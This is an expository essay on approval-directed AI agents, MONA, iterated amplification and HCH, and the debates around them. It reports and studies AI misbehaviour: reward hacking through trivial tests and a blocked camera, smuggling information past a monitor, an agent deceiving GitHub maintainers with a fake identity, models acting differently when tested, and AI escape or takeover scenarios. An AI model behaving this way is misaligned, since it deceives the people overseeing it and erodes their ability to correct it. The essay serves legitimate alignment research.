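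The problem is worse if Hugh can rate actions after Arthur has taken them. Arthur might predict that he will escape and then enter high ratings for whatever helped him escape. If he acts on those expected ratings now, he causes the escape. Christiano thought Arthur would have no built-in motive to start such a loop, and that the main danger was now an outsider who wanted one. In the worst case he described, somebody gets the chance to enter fraudulent ratings only because Arthur expected those ratings and changed his behaviour. Arthur might also come to believe he was in a simulation run by somebody trying to influence him.

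Christiano relied more on two other protections than on Arthur's way of comparing ratings. One is to make each action too small to contain a whole plan for seizing control. If Arthur sends a stream of bits to a motor, for example, each bit can count as an action. If Hugh has to rate whole plans, the danger returns, though Christiano thought it would be easier to handle because people could watch the plan unfold and step in. The other is for Hugh to rate each action as he would if Arthur had not taken it. The hacked Hugh's ratings then no longer count, which leaves NULL at 0.9 and HACK at 0.1 and removes the self-confirming prediction.

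### The easy and hard problems of wireheading

Wireheading means raising one's score by tampering with whatever produces it. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, split the problem into two parts in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), which helps to show where Arthur fits among other designs.

The easy problem arises in AIXI and standard reinforcement learning, where an agent predicts the reward it will receive and acts to increase it. Such an agent has a reason to hack the system that supplies the reward. Its designers could punish tampering, but they would have to foresee every kind of tampering while the agent kept getting smarter. A better solution is to have the agent judge future plans by its current utility function, instead of predicting what that part of the system will report later. A plan to rewrite the function then scores badly by the current one, which removes the incentive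 to tamper.

The hard problem arises when the utility function refers to people. Designers who cannot write down what is good will want to define it by how much humans like a plan. An agent can usually manipulate that by influencing the humans, without changing its own code.

In Demski's scheme, approval-directed agents avoid the hard problem because they maximise approval of each individual action rather than planning to maximise approval overall. A plan to win Hugh over during the next year, so that he later rates everything highly, gains Arthur nothing today unless Hugh approves of its first step. Demski named two problems with this design: how far anyone can trust a learned model of human evaluation, and how such a system can compete with systems that plan ahead.

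### Searching for Hugh's mistakes

The first of those problems exposes Arthur to an objection that small steps and careful ratings do not remove. Ryan Carey's worry about searching for the highest predicted rating, which Alex Turner shares, applies to errors in Hugh's own judgement as well as to errors in Arthur's model of him. Suppose Hugh is a superb judge by human standards and badly overrates only one action in every hundred thousand. If Arthur searches ten million actions, about a hundred of them will be ones that Hugh badly overrates, and Arthur will choose a mistake if any of these scores above the best honest action. This becomes more likely as he searches more actions.

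Hugh also has to learn what an action is before he can rate it, and some descriptions will distort his judgement. One reader asked in 2014 whether the agent would present its imagined overseer with whatever stimulus produced the most approval, even if that amounted to hypnosis. Arthur only has to find an action whose description would sway Hugh, predict the high rating, and act, so this can go wrong without any real person being hypnotised. Having Hugh rate the action as though it had not happened does not help, because the description distorts his judgement during the rating.

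Christiano accepted in his essay that an agent maximising Hugh's approval might find and take actions that Hugh rated highly because he did not understand them. To address the worry about hidden goals, he had proposed making Arthur's internal decisions approval-directed as well, and he hoped this would also keep Arthur from looking for actions that Hugh would misjudge. Limiting the number of actions Arthur considers is a cruder remedy, and it also rules out some good actions.

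### MONA: approval one step at a time

*MONA* tested part of the argument experimentally. The Google DeepMind team, whose senior author was Rohin Shah, cited Christiano's 2014 essay as setting out a similar conceptual target and turned the idea into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The optimization is myopic, or short-sighted, because training rewards the agent only for its present step. Its foresight has to come from the overseer, who estimates how much the step will help later.

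Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose, in situation s, the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + the expected total of later rewards.

MONA replaces the second term with the overseer's approval:

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must make that estimate without watching how things turn out.

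The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score through undesired behaviour that needs at least two combined steps. For example, an early step might weaken the evaluation of a later one. The team proved a theorem about which quantities an agent has an incentive to control, meaning that it could score higher by controlling them directly. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control the present situation and reward and all future ones, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the present situation, reward and approval.

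A MONA agent still has a reason to seek present approval by making a human rater believe that its current action will turn out well, as the team said. In this respect it is closer to the commenter's one-step AIXI than to Christiano's Arthur, because it learns from the score it actually receives for its action. If doing X could inflate the rating of X, training would favour X over Y.

In the test-writing experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten test cases for each problem, and another model scored them for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. It then wrote a program, and its reward depended on how many of its own tests the program passed. A model can easily exploit this by writing tests that a wrong program would pass. For example, if the task is to check whether a number is prime, tests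 that use only primes can all be correct, and a program that always answers "yes" passes every one.

The team trained the model with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA, using identical rewards and ten random seeds for each. Under ordinary training, the reward for passing tests also reinforced the earlier choice of easy tests. The model learned to write correct but trivial tests, earned high rewards, and produced programs that did badly on a separate set of good tests. Under MONA, the test-writing step got credit only for the tests' own score. The model earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. Both versions tried the cheat during training, so MONA's success can't be explained by the model never finding it. The researchers had to tell the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, because it was already too good at these problems for training to improve it much.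 They thought this instruction affected what it explored.

The camera experiment tested tampering over a longer series of moves. An agent on a small grid has to push one of two blocks into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera sees a block go in. Each block adds 1 to the reward and each move subtracts 0.01, so an agent that first pushes a block in front of the camera can score twice. The overseer's approval was based on the value each move would have for an agent following the intended plan. With that approval and a planning horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single block. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise they could find a horizon that gave good performance without the hack. In a third experiment, with simulated loan decisions,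 ordinary training taught a model to smuggle forbidden information past a monitor, and MONA did not.

In all of these settings, MONA prevented the hack without anyone having to detect it. This matters because training an agent against a monitor can teach it to evade the monitor. But the researchers built each setting around a hack they already knew about, and the two with language models lasted only two steps.

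### What MONA leaves open

Hacks that fit within one step remain possible. In the test-writing experiment, the model could still have written a program that recognised the expected tests and returned the stored answers. A chatbot can also tell users what they want to hear in a single step. The team advises keeping each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, and safely smaller than any step that could do unacceptable harm. Christiano relied on the same protection in 2014. Nobody knows how small the steps would need to be for a strongly superhuman system.

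Approval must also stay independent of results. When the researchers based approval on how a second model, no longer being trained, finished the task, the agent learned to pass that model hidden cues, and multi-step hacking returned. More capable overseers can bring the problem back in a less obvious way. If an overseer asks a prediction market how much reward an action will lead to, the traders may spot a hack that will work and correctly forecast a high reward. The overseer will then approve the hack without knowing it exists.

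This kind of safety limits how well an agent can perform, as it does for Arthur at chess. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, helped by a move that top players first took for a blunder. A MONA agent would have great difficulty learning that move, because no overseer would have approved of it in advance. In 2025 the team did not recommend MONA for systems then in use, whose hacks people could probably still find and fix.

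*MONA* also cites Richard Ngo's 2020 warning that a model trained this way may still learn to optimise for itself, and concedes that its method only removes an incentive. If training has given a model a lasting character with aims of its own, the model may pursue multi-step hacks that its training never rewarded. The theorem does not cover that case, because it concerns what the training objective rewards, not what the trained model aims for.

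A further difficulty is where the approval comes from. In the camera experiment it came from a correct plan that the researchers already had. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined what happens when the overseer has to be learned. The original team's released data gave a clear baseline for agents built on neural networks:

| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
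| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with a learned overseer (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

Heath's overseer consisted of two models, one predicting the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of a hack. The agent's approval score was the first probability minus the second. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it seldom did the task either. Heath attributes the poor performance to too little training, since that run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. The 0% hack rate is therefore weak evidence of safety, because an agent that can hardly push a block into a hole has little chance of blocking a camera first. The overseer had also learned from examples what this particular hack looked like, an advantage that real overseers may lack.

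### Christiano's warning in 2026

Christiano has become more alarmed about systems that learn to satisfy their graders. He helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) quotes him warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that by a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots", and that a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one who tried to stop the US military.

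In Field's summary, the two men worry that current training rewards a model for getting a high score, which is different from teaching it to help people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example came from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running Anthropic's model Claude had posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub to complete a challenge, and the project's maintainers stood in its way. The agent created a second identity, posing as a user of the software, to persuade them that its request was reasonable. The case shows a model deceiving the people who had to approve its work, over several steps that made sense only together. Those people were not training the model, so the case does not show an agent manipulating its own overseer.

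*Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano also said AI systems can recognise a test and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator is looking for. An overseer's ratings may therefore not reflect how such a system behaves when it isn't being tested. Patel (2026), summarising an interview that month in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but doesn't give any single current approach a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence.

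## From a helped overseer to iterated amplification

From the start, Christiano's plan depended on better graders. Arthur's decisions can be no better than Hugh's judgement of them, so Arthur can be very capable only if Hugh is too. On 21 December 2014, twenty days after the original essay, Christiano explained how to get a very capable Hugh by a method he called bootstrapping.

### Hugh asks Arthur for help

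A weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee an agent slightly smarter than itself. That agent can then oversee a still smarter one, and so on until technology, rather than the overseer, limits the process.

To arrange this, Christiano defined an action's rating as what Hugh would say if Arthur didn't act and Hugh were instead asked, "How do you rate action a?" Before answering, Hugh may consult Arthur. Suppose Arthur proposes signing a 200-page contract. Hugh can ask another instance of Arthur which clauses could cost him most. Answering Hugh is also an action, so that instance gives the answer Hugh would rate highest, and Hugh could consult Arthur about that rating too. The definition contains an endless chain of consultations, but nobody has to carry them all out.

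In practice, Arthur learns from examples. Each time he proposes an action, there is some chance that Hugh rates it, and Arthur uses the ratings to improve his model of Hugh's judgement. Arthur is a poor assistant at first, but he improves as the ratings accumulate. His help then makes Hugh a more intelligent overseer, who is better at judging Arthur's later actions. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes such a chain of agents as a hierarchy that makes the approvals of the human at the top more accurate.

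The improvement depends on Arthur giving honest advice. If he misleads Hugh about the contract, Hugh's rating will be wrong, and the next Arthur will learn from that rating. Christiano's later version therefore adds an agent that looks for faults.

### A proposer and a challenger

Christiano described this version in *Concrete approval-directed agents*, an essay that *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) dates to 2016. It uses two learning algorithms, A and B, and a human operator in Hugh's role. Whenever the system needs to act, it goes through these steps:

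1. A proposes an action. With 99% probability the system simply takes it.
2. In the remaining 1% of cases, B decides whether to challenge the proposal. If B doesn't, the system takes the action and B scores 0.
3. If B does, the operator reviews the proposal. She can start any number of further agents of the same kind to help her find and weigh its faults. B gets a chance to challenge everything these helpers do, not just 1% of it.
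4. The operator gives A a score of +1 or −1 for the proposal, and B a score of +1 or −1 for the challenge.
5. The system discards the proposal and asks A for a new one.

If B thinks the operator will uphold a challenge with probability p, it expects a score of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, for challenging. Staying silent scores 0, so B should challenge whenever p is above one half. A learns only from the proposals the operator scores, and in effect chooses every action as if she were going to score it. The operator reviews at most one in a hundred of the system's main actions, though the helpers' actions may add to her work.

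Christiano wanted an approval-directed agent to do anything that other AI could do, without needing many more resources, and in a way its operator would accept. If people could train an AI to design a rocket because rockets helped it make paperclips, an approval-directed agent should be able to design one too, without unwelcome side effects. He thought this depended on three hopes.

He called one of them explicability, meaning that AI systems must be able to explain their choices nearly as well as they make them. This is a lot to ask, since it is much easier to train a drone by how well it flies than to build one that can explain to an operator why a particular motor command was right.

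Efficacy means that an operator with AI helpers can evaluate a proposal as if she were as smart as they are. She has to do this without any outside measure of success, because all direction ultimately comes from her choices.

Soundness means that A can't learn to score highly by undermining the evaluation. Christiano noted that the operator can recover from some attacks, such as a lie that B exposes, but not from others, such as a threat or a break-in that makes her register approval before B can object. Running the procedure would reveal weaknesses that people could fix, but this doesn't help where even a few failures are unacceptable. In another essay on Arbital, Christiano noted that A has a reason to manipulate the score only when a human will see its proposal. Even so, A would be optimising proposals that might distort the operator's judgement as soon as she looked at them, and some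 safety researchers thought this ruled the approach out.

An earlier version also had a safeguard called a "watchdog", a slightly less intelligent algorithm, C, that would filter anything from A or B before the operator read it. Christiano dropped the watchdog when he realised that A and B might implicitly communicate with C, so C's limited intelligence guaranteed nothing. He warned that this might be "a bad omen of surprises to come".

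### Agents with only as much foresight as their users

One remedy Christiano suggested for manipulation was to train systems to imitate people instead of seeking their approval. Imitators, like approval-directed agents, are act-based. Christiano thought act-based agents were robust to moderate errors about what people want, but they have only as much foresight as the user.

For these agents to act wisely, their users must be roughly their intellectual peers. Christiano thought this might be realistic. A person could take a few days, for instance, to evaluate a decision that an AI made in seconds. Users could also get help from other act-based agents, or delegate the evaluation to people they trust. He meant the arrangement to last only until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable than it was then.

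Christiano was less sure what separates act-based agents from ordinary goal-directed ones. A chess player's preferences can range from narrow ones, about each step of the thinking that produces a move, to broader ones about the move itself, keeping a bishop, winning the game, earning respect by winning and living a fulfilling life. Christiano did not know where in this range the robustness to errors disappears.

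### Humans consulting HCH

In January 2016 Christiano named the ideal form of a helped overseer HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", after Yudkowsky suggested a recursive acronym. In HCH, Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it with access to the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano considered HCH the best available way to define a person's enlightened judgement precisely.

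If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, nobody does any work, but the process can finish if he answers the questions he can and splits the rest into smaller ones. For example, if he can't prove a conjecture, he might see that it would follow from three simpler results and send each to a copy, who may split it again. But the definition can have bad solutions. One reader imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer, which would be consistent with the definition. Christiano agreed that designers would have to rule out such solutions themselves.

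Another reader asked what HCH could do if it were limited to ten levels, with each person given a day to think and ten questions to ask the level below. Christiano guessed that it could go from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass on references to material they had not read. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion person-days of work, or three million person-years, but no one in it works for more than a day. The reader doubted the estimate because a day is too short even to become fluent in calculus.

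Nobody can build the infinite tree, so a real system must approximate it. It can learn to predict what a human would say after consulting it, or it can learn to give the answer that such a human would rate highest, as a bootstrapped Arthur does. Christiano's intuition was that a system trained to get high ratings could probably fully use its underlying abilities, but one trained to predict the human probably could not.

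### One round of iterated amplification

Iterated amplification turns this idea into a way of training neural networks. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed it for tasks that no person can perform or judge alone. Its example is comparing two designs for a public transport system, where human judgement may be poor and each new piece of evidence about long-term results takes ten years to arrive.

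Iterated amplification kept the central idea of bootstrapping, in which a human helped by copies of the current model produces the training signal for the next one, with no outside measure of success. But the model now answers questions instead of choosing actions, and the human splits each question into parts instead of rating the model's proposals. In the 2018 version, the model also learns to reproduce the answer that the human and the copies reach together, rather than to produce answers that the human rates highly.

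One experimental task shows how a round works. The model gets a table that sends each of 64 items to another item, and has to say where an item ends up after a given number of moves. Suppose the model can already follow the table for four moves and is asked where item 5 ends up after eight.

1. The human asks a copy of the model where item 5 is after four moves. The copy says item 19.
2. The human asks another copy where item 19 goes after four moves. It says item 40, so the human answers 40.
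3. A second model learns from records like this to imitate the human's part, which consists of choosing the smaller questions and combining the answers.
4. This imitation of the human and copies of the main model work through many more questions together.
5. The main model learns to give the resulting answers directly, without splitting the question.

The model can now handle eight moves by itself, so in a later round the human can use it to answer questions about sixteen. At the start, the model answers at random, and the human can handle only questions that need no help. In the actual training, all these steps ran at the same time. The model always lags a little behind the team it learns from. The team also makes slightly more mistakes on a harder question than the model makes on the easier ones the team relies on.

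The other tasks were working out the value of a variable from a chain of 64 definitions, adding up a function's values over inputs that fit a pattern, finding the distance between two points in a network, and finding which tree of a forest a point belongs to. On all five tasks, amplification did almost as well as ordinary training on the correct answers, with at worst a modest slowdown and about twice the computation per question. Amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, depending on the task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples.

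However, no person took part, and a hand-written program did the splitting, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can break up real problems this way. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a computer network. A person might divide the job into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and combinations of the two. The team argued that the division needn't be efficient, because ten copies that together do 10% better than one still provide something to learn from. But in 2026 Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would work like a human brain, called research on humans supervising more capable AI in this way a dead end.

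### Approval or imitation

Christiano and colleagues expected that for many important uses they would train the model to maximise a reward learned from the helped human, so approval would again guide the training. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, lists two separate proposals: imitative amplification, which trains a model to say what the helped human would say, and approval-based amplification, which trains it to say what the helped human would approve of.

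The case for imitation is that people can describe where it leads. A perfect imitator with unlimited training would be equivalent to HCH, which consists entirely of humans whom its designers can choose and instruct. The approval-based version leads instead to a tree in which humans alternate with models, each trying to win the approval of the helped human below. Each model has a reason to fool its judge, hide facts or make its internal workings harder to inspect, so Hubinger thought it would be hard to guarantee that the tree was safe.

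The case for training on approval rather than imitation is that people often recognise good ideas they could never have produced. A model trained to seek approval might find arguments no human would think of, while an imitator fails if the task needs insights that a tree of humans can't reproduce. The model may also learn more per example from ratings than from a simple measure of how closely it matched a human's answer. But people also approve of persuasive bad ideas, and if those ideas take years to fail, approval-based training will look better than it is.

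In an online discussion of Hubinger's argument, a participant who had corresponded with Christiano said that Christiano had also moved towards approval because a helped overseer might become too capable for the model to copy. A pupil who tries to copy a grandmaster's moves without understanding them may play worse than one whose own moves are graded. The participant suggested that the overseer could simplify its answers, as a teacher does for a child.

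Another commenter wanted to use imitation wherever possible and approval only where necessary, but suspected that many problems can't be solved without a search for highly rated answers. If a human in the tree runs such a search, imitating that human brings back the danger that imitation was meant to avoid. Hubinger proposed instructing the humans not to run such searches. That could make the system safer, but could also prevent it from solving the problems that make amplification worth building.

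### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky published a long critique of amplification in May 2018, with Christiano's replies. His main objection was that good parts don't necessarily make a good whole. He borrowed John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules to produce fluent Chinese replies. The man can't influence the replies, because he doesn't understand them. Similarly, a tree of decent people who each see one small piece of a problem may carry out a plan that none of them understands, and their decency won't affect it.

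Yudkowsky asked how people who start the day knowing only arithmetic, and have just enough time to learn algebra, could together invent an advanced, calculus-based method for training neural networks. He argued that they would either fail or be blindly running a more intelligent program whose aims they couldn't check.

Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming that a system is aligned whenever its parts are. In his view misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures, such as a search for whatever will win approval. He hoped to start with weak agents that contain no such pressures, combine them without adding any, and repeat. He agreed that amplification works only if people can increase a system's abilities in this way. He thought the disagreement was really about how far people can divide intellectual work, and proposed settling it with experiments on simple tasks. The 2018 experiment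 couldn't settle it, because its designers chose tasks they already knew how to divide.

The two also disagreed about imitation. Yudkowsky found it attractive because an exact copy of a good person would be as trustworthy as the original. But he argued that copying someone exactly is harder than outperforming them, just as perfectly imitating a great Go player's style is harder than beating him. An AI that could do this would, in his view, already be dangerously powerful, and people would have to trust it before they had a method for making AI trustworthy. A later reply pointed out that progress in language models had made this argument look much less convincing than in 2018, since models can now imitate a great deal of human writing without being superintelligent.

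But a convincing imitation may still contain something extra. Yudkowsky's example was a program that solves Rubik's Cubes and secretly sends mobile phone signals. It is easy to test that the program solves cubes, but much harder to test that it does nothing else. Christiano accepted this and didn't rely on perfect imitation. He hoped that a smarter, amplified overseer with access to the model's internal reasoning would spot the hidden purpose, and that other methods would find the rare situations in which a model behaves badly. If either proved impossible, he said, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

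Speed was another concern. Yudkowsky recalled an earlier version that checked a million predictors against one another, which would make the system about a million times slower. Christiano agreed that this was unacceptable and thought even a tenfold slowdown was almost hopeless, but he had since turned to other techniques. Yudkowsky still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use, because few other proposals addressed any part of the problem directly.

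### Approval without amplification

Byrnes agrees with much of Yudkowsky's critique but wants to keep approval-direction. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, from March 2026, he argues that amplified systems would never be powerful enough to matter much and would be part of the background, as search engines are. One reason he gives is that imitation can't teach a system how to keep learning. A commenter objected that arguments for such limits may rule out too much, since GPT-5.4 Pro had solved an open problem from the FrontierMath collection. But people can check a solution in mathematics, and amplification is for tasks whose results they can't check.

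Byrnes uses human pride as a working example of approval-direction. In his example, Alex takes pride in his honesty, which puts him off tricking Hugh, the person he admires. In effect, an imagined Hugh evaluates plans in Alex's mind. Byrnes attributes Alex's pride to "Approval Reward", his name for a proposed innate drive that gives people a small burst of pleasure when they see themselves as the kind of person that someone they admire would want them to be.

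One commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that Alex avoids tricks because Hugh would turn against him if Hugh found out. A second commenter thought that people who work on philosophy or long-term strategy mainly want the approval of other actual humans, not imagined ones. Byrnes replied to the second that some people act on their self-image even when they are confident that nobody will ever know, or that those they care about most will despise them for it. It doesn't matter to him that most people aren't like this, because if a few people sometimes are, a brain can work this way and researchers can study how.

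The analogy leaves two problems unsolved. One is that the AI's learned stand-in for Hugh may come to differ from the real Hugh. Pride doesn't prevent this, since Alex acts on his belief about what Hugh values, and that belief could be wrong. Christiano's answer was to keep asking the real Hugh, giving him better help each time. Byrnes rejects that answer but has no replacement.

The other problem is that Hugh can't judge ideas he doesn't understand. Byrnes notes that a physicist working on string theory might try to live up to a religious figure or even a cartoon character, neither of whom could evaluate the physics. Imagined approval can therefore guide someone's conduct without limiting their expertise. But it can only rule out actions that the physicist recognises as wrong. An imagined Hugh has no reason to object to a plan whose harm lies in technical details he can't follow.

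One commenter doubted that humans have solved this problem either, and suggested that the most brilliant people might go into mathematics, where others can check their work, and avoid philosophy and long-term strategy because nobody can check their work there. Another commenter proposed rewarding the AI for explanations that a simulated human can understand, which is close to Christiano's hope for explicability. Byrnes says he doesn't know whether the analogy leads to a complete plan for safe AI.
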